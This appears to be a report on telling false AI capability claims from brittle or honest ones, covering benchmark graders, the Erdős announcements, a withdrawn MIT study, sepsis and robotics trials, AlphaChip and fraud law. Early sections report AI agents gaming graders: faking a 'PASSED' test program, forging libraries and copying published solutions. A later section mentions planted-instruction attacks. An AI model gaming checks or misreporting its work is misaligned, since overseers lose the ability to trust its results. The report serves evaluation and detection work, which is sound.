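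Tallow's maker could make the same mistake by letting an AI agent rewrite the invoice-reading code overnight. If the scoring program leaves the correct amounts in a file on the same computer, a version of the code that copies them would score 100%. Without anyone having lied, the engineers would find what looks like a breakthrough the next morning.

Graders that can be gamed are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks in five agent benchmarks and found that leading models, given only the task description, could game the grader in 323 of them (16%). NIST, the US standards agency, notes that researchers have long known about this behavior. A company that publishes a hundredfold speedup without reading the programs credited with it may still believe its claim, but it has ignored a known risk.

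### Checks on a grader

One check is to rerun the output on a fresh machine with nothing left over from the original test. A kernel that relied on an old answer in memory will then fail, as will an agent that altered its testing software. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted agent that edited none of the code it was supposed to fix. It replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and the old grader gave it full marks. Some real agents that could not download a missing library forged one outside their submitted code. Their solutions passed in their own workspace but failed on a clean copy. A clean rerun can't catch a forgery inside the submitted code, so the researchers also inspected the submissions.

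A claimed speedup can be shown to be false without rerunning the code if it exceeds the hardware's physical limits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can perform at most 990 trillion of these a second, so the calculation takes at least about 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only 0.03 milliseconds and can happen at the same time. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, a genuine kernel can be at most about 1.4 times as fast, so a claimed tenfold speedup must be wrong. If PyTorch takes 14 milliseconds, a tenfold speedup is possible, and the claim has to be checked another way.

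An impossible-looking speed can also come from a badly designed task. Some KernelBench tasks required computing the average of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive shares adding up to 1. That average is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading the input is correct and extremely fast, but its speed doesn't measure the developer's skill at writing kernels.

A second grader helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If each grader wrongly accepts 10% of bad outputs, both will accept only 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they read the answer from the same contaminated memory. The second grader should come from someone who has not copied the first, and it should use different inputs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gave agents an easily computed score to improve and used a separate set of realistic tasks to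 check whether the improvement was real. Stanford Scaling Intelligence has automated checks but still recommends reading the highest-scoring outputs by hand.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Grader errors are also common in widely used tests. OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding flawed tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a new version of SWE-Bench Pro after repairing 391 of the original 731 public tasks and removing another 89, or 66% in total.

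| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or environment at fault | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
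| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. Agents were instructed to use the folder's name when they couldn't read an application's own name. They returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No system had solved the task in the earlier tests, but all five systems solved it after engineers added the missing detail to the instructions.

In 223 of the repaired tasks, the engineers changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running a whole repository's tests when only a few mattered. That defect could make a grade wrong but did not always do so, so it doesn't follow that 66% of past grades were false. Dan and colleagues also cite a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even at that lower rate, a company can't treat a three-point lead on the old version as meaningful.

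Most of the defects in the table would understate a system's ability, but open internet access inflated scores. One leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks when the testers blocked GitHub, which hosts the code. The 114 lost successes are worth about 16 percentage points on a 731-task test, though ordinary variation between runs may explain a few of them. A company could have quoted its official score accurately and still overstated or understated its system's ability by many points.

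The repairs took 23 engineers 404 hours. After rewriting a task's instructions, the engineers gave the new version to another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the change only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. They also checked the problems that language models had flagged in the tests, and found no basis for the flagged problem in 45 of 200 tasks from the last round of audits. An investigator who uses a language model to find grader errors therefore needs to check the errors it reports.

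### The Erdős claim

A false claim can also come from misdescribing a correct result. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about one that looked too easy to be open. It pointed him to a paper containing the solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

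The claim became stronger as people at OpenAI repeated it. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper solving the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized.

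Weil more likely made an honest mistake, because Sellke's more accurate wording was already public and Bloom could easily refute the claim. But the mistake was careless, since Weil could have asked Sellke what GPT-5 had done. The Decoder notes that another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, knew the solutions came from the literature and still wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions". That phrase can accurately describe finding a paper, but most readers would take it to mean a new proof. His wording doesn't show whether he noticed the ambiguity.

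Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, made the same mistake on Christmas Day 2025, when he posted what he believed was the first autonomous AI solution to an open Erdős problem. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper, and Barreto admitted the error. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports the mathematician's warning that this had already happened several times. After these public examples, a company has little excuse for announcing a solution without first searching the literature.

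AI has since proved many new results on Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in January 2026. In May, Google DeepMind announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, and an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. OpenAI published ten more results in August, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

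Bloom then chose 68 hard open problems for a benchmark described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two on a fixed budget of $300 per problem, and five when researchers allowed more attempts and money. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had proved those ten results is still false, but it is no reason to doubt that AI can solve open problems.

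OpenAI also changed what it publishes with such claims. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) relays Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate. When OpenAI released another large set of results in October 2026, it included the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A public history already listed three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones.

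### The MIT paper

Outsiders could examine Sakana's kernels and the papers GPT-5 had found, but not the data behind a paper that Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted in November 2024. He wrote that an unnamed US company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data* lists the reported gains: 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The paper was cited in testimony to Congress, and the journal Nature covered it.

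On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. It asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn, which it described as a step to "mitigate the effects of misconduct". MIT did not disclose the outcome of its internal review, citing privacy law and its own policies. It did not say what the misconduct was or that anyone had invented the data.

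MIT thus told readers not to rely on the findings but did not explain how the data had come about. FitzGerald argues in *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud* that institutions should generally assess whether data are valid separately from whether anyone committed fraud, because validity is easier to settle. Readers can then be warned sooner.

Several clues had raised doubts, mostly about where the data came from. In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart of the Wall Street Journal report that Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in January 2025 to two MIT professors who had championed the research. Elkan thought the tool seemed too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two US materials companies, 3M and Corning, that employed so many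 scientists, and he didn't see why either would keep such a success secret. Both companies later told the newspaper they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

That January, Corning also filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles such disputes, found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. The owner of the address could send e-mails that appeared to come from Corning, but the registration alone doesn't show that anyone did.

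Specialists noticed problems in the paper itself. Written by a materials scientist after MIT's announcement, The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* questions how one student could have measured the novelty of metals, polymers and other materials on a single scale without explaining how to make them comparable. The company's scientists were also spread unusually evenly across unrelated fields, and nearly every result was clear and statistically significant.

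Clean results by themselves are weak evidence of fabrication. Suppose a study tests eight independent effects, all real, with 80% statistical power for each. All eight will be significant only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), but with 99% power this rises to 92%. A study of 1,018 people can have high power when the effects are large, and related outcomes tend to succeed together. The missing explanation of how novelty was measured is harder to excuse, because a genuine study would have needed a method to produce the results.

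Earlier drafts also conflicted with later ones. Dugan and Lahart found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 that September, and AI's share of ideas fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Researchers sometimes redefine a team or remove bad records, so the changes could be innocent, but a supervisor comparing the drafts would have had good reason to ask for the raw data.

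Toner-Rodgers did not respond to the newspaper. It reports that he told fellow students the data came from a real company, and that he had faked the agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. If his supervisors had checked the arrangement with the company, using contact details they found themselves, they could have discovered the problem before the paper spread.

### Conduct after a challenge

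It is tempting to judge people by how quickly they correct a mistake, but the time also depends on what critics can prove.

| Claim | What outsiders could examine | Time to public correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's speedups | The kernels | Days |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | The old papers and Bloom's definition of "open" | Days |
| The MIT paper | The text but not the data | About six months |

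Sakana had little to gain from delay once anyone could run its kernels. A fraudulent company in the same position might also apologize within a week to limit the damage. An honest company may take longer because its engineers have to find the cause, and its lawyers may fear that customers will use an early admission in court. MIT had not made the disputed claim, but it still had to complete a confidential review and follow privacy rules before speaking.

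Suppose, with invented figures, that one failed claim in ten is fraudulent, and that half of honest companies but only a quarter of fraudulent ones publish a correction within a week. A quick correction then lowers the probability of fraud from 10% to about 5%, while a slow one raises it to about 14%. If lawyers delay most honest companies too, a slow correction is even weaker evidence of fraud.

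A specific account of the mistake is more useful because outsiders can test it. If a grader was reading old answers from memory, clearing the memory should make the affected kernels fail. A company that invented its figures would have trouble producing a bug that generates them. Suppose the probability of fraud is initially 10%, and that 40% of honest companies but only 5% of fraudulent ones publish an explanation that outsiders confirm. A confirmed explanation then lowers the probability of fraud to about 1.4%, while the lack of one raises it only to about 15%, because most honest companies don't publish one either.

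Even if a bug is confirmed to explain every false figure, the company might have found it months earlier and kept advertising. Dated test logs can help establish when engineers first saw the problem. But honest companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold logs, such as protecting customer data, and dishonest ones can release only the harmless parts. Settling the question may require internal documents, which a later section covers.

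Disclosing unfavorable facts that critics have not yet found is some of the best evidence of honesty. Sakana disclosed exploits beyond the one main_horse had found, which is stronger evidence than how quickly it responded. The founder of Glaive disclosed a bug that had inflated two of Reflection 70B's scores, though he did not explain the private endpoint's behavior. But a guilty company can admit a small fault to distract from a larger one, so an investigator should check whether the admitted fault is big enough to explain the failed claim.

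Repeating a claim is incriminating only if whoever repeats it has good reason to know it is false. When people online accused Xpeng of hiding a person inside its robot, the company was right to stand by its claim and open the robot's leg. Toner-Rodgers presented his research at a workshop in March 2025, after his professors had taken their concerns to MIT's disciplinary committee. Someone who believed in his data might have done the same, though it looks bad in hindsight. It would have been incriminating for Sakana to advertise the hundredfold speedup again after confirming the memory exploit.

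Investigators should save the original claim before it changes. Weil's post is gone, and the page where Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer now carries the revised paper's title and abstract. Replacing a false claim helps new readers, but without a dated copy of the original, investigators will struggle to show what the company first promised or whether it later repeated the promise.

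## Real but brittle performance

Performance is real but brittle when a product works well under some conditions and much worse when the inputs, users or setting change. Tallow's maker could run an honest test, with fresh invoices, a sound grader and a single version of the product, and still sell something that fails in a customer's office. The 96% would accurately measure how well Tallow reads typed English invoices scanned in an office by staff who know to lay the page straight.

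Small differences from the test conditions can make Tallow fail or appear to fail. A customer's suppliers may write 1.250,00 where the test invoices had 1,250.00, or a user may upload four invoices as one file. An office manager may rewrite the standing instructions and drop the line telling Tallow to ignore delivery notes. If the customer's accounting program cuts off long reference numbers, the customer will see a reading error that Tallow didn't make. Tallow may also read an invoice correctly on Monday and misread the same one on Tuesday, because most language models pick their tokens partly at random.

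### The pattern that points to brittleness

An investigator can distinguish brittleness from other explanations by starting with the company's own test and then changing its conditions one at a time.

| What the investigator runs | Brittle performance | Contamination | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items, original conditions | Success repeats | Success repeats | Success usually doesn't repeat |
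| New items of the same kind, original conditions | Success holds | Success falls | No reason to expect the claimed rate |
| New items, conditions further and further away | Success falls with distance | Success is already lower and may fall again | No reason to expect the claimed rate |

Tallow might score 96% on the original invoices, 95% on new ones of the same kind, 90% on crooked scans, 81% on phone photographs and 70% on photographs of creased paper. With contamination, the big drop would come between the first two figures, where only the choice of invoices has changed. If the maker had invented the 96%, the first rerun would probably not reproduce it, unless the invented figure happened to be close to the real score. The investigator should use the same grader throughout, because a stricter one can lower the scores by itself.

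Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. New test items that look similar to the originals may be harder, as they were in the replica of ImageNet. A model that has seen the test questions can also be brittle.

The pattern also doesn't rule out fraud. It shows why the product fails, but the makers may have known that it fails on photographs and still advertised it to people who photograph their invoices. A drop in performance doesn't always make the claim false, either. If the advertisement specifies clean scans of typed invoices, a poor score on creased paper doesn't contradict it.

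### Testing a claimed rate

Before looking for a cause, the investigator should check that chance alone can't explain the shortfall. A company claims 90% success, and an outsider who repeats the test sees 15 successes in 20 trials. If the claim is true and the trials are independent, the probability of 15 or fewer successes is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k), summed over k = 0 to 15,

which is about 4%. (C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed.) That is reasonable evidence against the claim. How strong it is depends on the rival explanation: exactly 15 successes is about six times as probable if the true rate is 75% as it is if the true rate is 90%.

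Critics can select results too. If ten outsiders each run 20 trials of a product that succeeds 90% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that at least one sees 15 successes or fewer. An article reporting only that result would mislead readers in the same way as a demo showing only the best of thirty takes.

Twenty trials are also too few to reliably catch an overstated success rate. A product with a true rate of 80% gets 16 or more right about 63% of the time, so it usually passes. With 100 trials, an investigator who flags any product with 84 or fewer successes catches the 80% product about 87% of the time and wrongly flags a 90% product only 4% of the time.

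If a product makes no mistakes in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A product with a true failure rate of f has a (1 − f)^n chance of making no mistakes in n trials, and that chance falls to 5% when f ≈ 3/n. Twenty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, and 300 with up to about 1%. A company that advertises 99.9% reliability needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support that figure at the same confidence level.

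### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 70% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. It will succeed in all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. A company can truthfully report the first number to a customer who needs the second. The first number is useful if someone can easily recognize a successful attempt, for example by running a program against reliable tests, but not if the agent has only one chance to get each task right, as when it sends a firm's payments.

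The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose agent A always completes seven of ten tasks and never completes the other three, while agent B completes each of the ten on 70% of attempts. Both average 70%, but if each task is run five times, A succeeds all five times on seven tasks, and B can be expected to do so on fewer than two. A's customer can learn which three tasks to give to a person, but B's customer has to check every result because any task might fail.

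*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this property outcome consistency, and distinguishes it from whether the agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs stay stable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, calculates outcome consistency by dividing the variance of each task's results by 0.25, the maximum for a success-or-failure outcome, then averaging across tasks and subtracting the average from 1. Agent A scores 1. Agent B's variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it scores 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1, so any advertised consistency score should come with the success rate.

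Repeating a task under the same conditions does not show how well a product works when conditions change. *Defining AI Agents* therefore distinguishes between robustness to reworded instructions, to a different operating environment, to infrastructure faults and to deliberate attacks. One benchmark it describes, AgentDojo, measures how useful an agent is both in normal operation and when an attacker has planted instructions to divert it. If Tallow reads 96% of invoices with its maker's prompt and 80% with prompts that customers wrote, a buyer needs to know both figures.

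*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a reporting format that keeps such results separate instead of blending them into one score. It requires testers to set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that a company can't decide afterwards that 80% was good enough. The profile also covers how severe the agent's errors are and how well it recovers from them.

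Repeated runs can reveal faulty tests as well as unreliable agents. Many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 did not solve consistently turned out to be faulty. Answer.AI's 20-task trial of Devin measured its average success rate in that workplace, but repeating each task would have shown whether Devin resembled agent A or agent B.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a hospital stay. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a patient without it.

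In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives an AUC of 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

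Epic and the researchers had measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic had measured how well the model anticipated the sepsis that clinicians recognized, but hospitals wanted help with the cases clinicians miss.

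Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The threshold can explain the number of false alarms but not the AUC, which compares patients' scores without using a threshold. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more than 67% of the cases. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, because a hospital might accept many false alarms to treat them sooner, though it would have to handle about 38 alerts for each of those patients.

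A later study of 77,000 patients suggests why the model looked better in some tests than in others. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model apparently drew on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so a correct prediction could give the doctor no new information.

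Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, so some testers did see the performance Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies and reports an AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which suggests that nearly all the spread between results reflects real differences rather than chance.

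In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals could adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
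|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time, Epic's own AUC range of 0.83 to 0.86 fairly described what outsiders found. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

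The model's performance still varies a great deal with the setting. At Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. It did best where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worst at the two centers that treat the most complicated illnesses. Epic advises against relying on the scores until a blood count is available, so the study had to exclude the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria in their first hour, before they had one. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own records, so the results don't cover a hospital that installs it unadjusted.

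Testers' choices can change the result even when the model and the set of patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition they had trained the model on, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are fairly easy to rank below the seriously ill. A vendor who quoted 0.94 and a critic who quoted 0.75 would both be reporting the study accurately.

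### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Test conditions are more concrete with robots, because someone has to put the objects back between attempts. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind called its most capable model for controlling robots. The launch included a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in containers. The company reported a success rate of 96%.

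The headline of Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) leaves out the task. The announcement itself left out more important details. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line ran.

The uncertainty in the 96% success rate depends on the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the interval is about 94% to 97.5%. These intervals assume independent trials, but fifty picks from one bin on one morning may not be independent, since they may all benefit from the same good lighting.

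An outsider also needs to know what counted as a trial. If it was a single bracket, the robot would place all ten brackets in a container correctly only about 66% of the time, as with Tallow's ten-field invoices. If it was a whole container of ten, the robot was placing single brackets correctly about 99.6% of the time, which is far more impressive.

Resets can also raise a reported success rate. A robot that grasps a bracket on 80% of attempts, and gets a second attempt after each failure, ends up with a success rate of 1 − 0.2² = 96%. That figure is fair if the robot notices the failure, tries again by itself and keeps up with the production line. If a technician picked the bracket off the floor and restarted the program, the 96% includes human work. The outsider should ask for a log of every attempt, including who touched what and which failures the testers excluded as equipment faults.

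Finally, the outsider should ask which conditions varied. The bins might have been full or nearly empty, and the robot might have handled two bracket shapes or forty. Pooling the two plants' results could hide 99% in one and 93% in the other. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports Apptronik chief executive Jeff Cardenas as saying that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real production line. The size of that drop would be direct evidence about brittleness and more useful than the 96%. A buyer would also want to know whether a new bracket requires another few weeks of training.

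Google DeepMind's other success rates vary widely by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists rates for the same model of 93% at closing a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging mug and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The company's July figures for the previous model, collected in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, vary even between closely related tasks. An Apollo robot picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. With a different pair of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in.

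The company published its weak results, which made it harder for readers to mistake the 96% for a general success rate. None of the missing details suggests deception, and a proof of concept doesn't need a full engineering report. But until Google DeepMind or Mercedes-Benz supplies those details, the 96% is evidence of little beyond performance on brackets in two plants.

### AlphaChip and the two readings of a failed replication

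When outsiders repeat a test and get a worse result, the original claim may be false, or the outsiders may have changed something the system needs. Google's chip-design system, AlphaChip, has been the subject of such a dispute for years.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to decide where blocks of circuitry should go on a chip. Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described it in *Nature* in June 2021. Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* notes that they compared it with an unspecified human expert. This choice of comparison made the claim hard to check from the start. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher at Binghamton University, said he had never before seen a paper without a good comparison point, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*.

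Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer, wrote a rival paper in which two approaches using basic software outperformed AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it and fired him in March 2022. A year later, Communications of the ACM reported that a leading outside researcher had also found the method did not perform as claimed. In September 2023, Nature attached an editor's note to the Google paper. The next day it withdrew an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego. Kahng had also reviewed the paper and had changed his assessment of it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

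*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply from Google's researchers, objects that the outside test skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practices on earlier chips before it sees a new one. It also says the test used a twentieth as many of the programs that gather training experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and used chips unlike modern ones.

These objections are serious. A method meant to learn from experience can't show its main advantage without any, so a poor result might be weak evidence about the system Google described. But the objections also narrow the claim. If AlphaChip beats other methods only after pre-training and with Google's computing resources, its success is real but brittle, because a chip company without these can't expect the same advantage.

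Invented figures can illustrate how much the mismatch matters. Suppose a method that works as claimed fails in 50% of replications that use a different training setup but in only 10% of those that match the original, while a method that doesn't work fails in 95% of both kinds. A failed replication is then 1.9 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true when the setup differed, and 9.5 times as likely when it matched. Starting from even odds, the failure raises the probability that the claim is false to about 66% with a different setup and 90% with a matching one.

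The published description of the original setup was incomplete. Nature later published an addendum disclosing that the study had used coordinate data from commercial design software, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*. If those coordinates already put the circuits in roughly good positions, the commercial software deserves some of the credit. Critics who followed the published description could not have known to include the coordinates.

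Google also points to its use of AlphaChip in chips across Alphabet, its parent company. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chipmaker, has announced that it will use the system too. This is decent evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that they are better than the layouts another program would have produced. Madden told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

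The accusation of fraud came from Chatterjee, who sued for wrongful dismissal. He alleged that Google had withheld material information during talks over a large cloud-computing deal, and that presenting the technology as revolutionary would have been unethical because the company's own tests contradicted that claim. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, but *AlphaChip (controversy)* reports that the court refused because he had plausibly alleged retaliation. The ruling meant that his allegations, if true, would support a lawsuit, and did not establish that anyone had committed fraud.

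Google gives a different account, summarized in Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Google says the whistleblower admitted to an internal investigator that he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". It also says that Nature's investigation ended in April 2024 "entirely in our favor", and the journal removed its editor's note that September. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and critic of the paper, replied that none of the major concerns had been addressed. The end of the investigation is evidence against misconduct, but it doesn't show that the results can be replicated.

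A better experiment would run Google's full method, including pre-training, extra computing power and any starting coordinates, on public chip designs that both sides had accepted beforehand. Well-tuned rival programs would work on the same designs with the same starting information. The testers would then remove those three elements from Google's method one at a time. If AlphaChip won with the full method but lost its lead as the testers removed them, both Google's result and the failed replications could be right. If it didn't win even with the full method, Google could no longer blame the critics' setup.

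## What shows that a company knew its claim was false

To show that somebody knew a capability claim was false, an investigator has to establish what a particular person had learned by the date of the claim. How much proof of knowledge the law requires depends on who brings the case and under which rule.

### What US law requires

The main federal law on securities fraud prohibits lying to people who buy or sell securities, including shares in a private start-up. The SEC has to prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it was material, and that the speaker had scienter, a culpable state of mind. A statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, as Nisli explains in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Prosecutors often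 add a charge of wire fraud, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to defraud and used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through a material falsehood.

In securities cases, every federal appeals court that has considered the question accepts some form of recklessness as scienter. The risk of misleading people has to be so obvious that the speaker must have seen it, so a careless mistake is not enough. A speaker who strongly suspects that a claim is false and deliberately avoids finding out can also count as knowing it is false. A company that never looks for test questions in its training data therefore has a good defense only while it has no strong reason to expect them there.

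Two provisions on the sale of securities, including the one the SEC used against Presto Automation, require proof only of negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care.

The FTC has to prove even less, because an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, whatever the advertiser intended. An objective claim such as "96% accurate" also implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. If the company doesn't have that evidence, called substantiation, before it makes the claim, the advertisement is deceptive even if later tests confirm the figure.

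Suppose Tallow reads 70% of invoices, but its chief executive tells investors and customers that it reads 96%. If she had already seen the 70% result, she may have committed fraud. If she ignored a memo warning that the scoring program accepted wrong amounts, a court might find her reckless. If she relied on a test that any competent engineer would have called too easy, she may have been negligent. If the test was sound by the standards of the time, the claim is an honest failure, but the FTC could still order the company to stop making it.

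### Claims without support

Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate, when the best published figure for non-academic text was 74.5%. The FTC did not have to show who at the company knew this, but an investigator trying to prove fraud would first find out who had opened the students' thesis before the advertisement ran. Workado settled, and the final order of August 2025 requires it to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim.

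DoNotPay, which sold automated help with legal problems, called its product "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. The lack of testing was central to the FTC's case, but in a fraud case the company could have used it as a defense, by arguing that nobody had seen a result that contradicted the claim.

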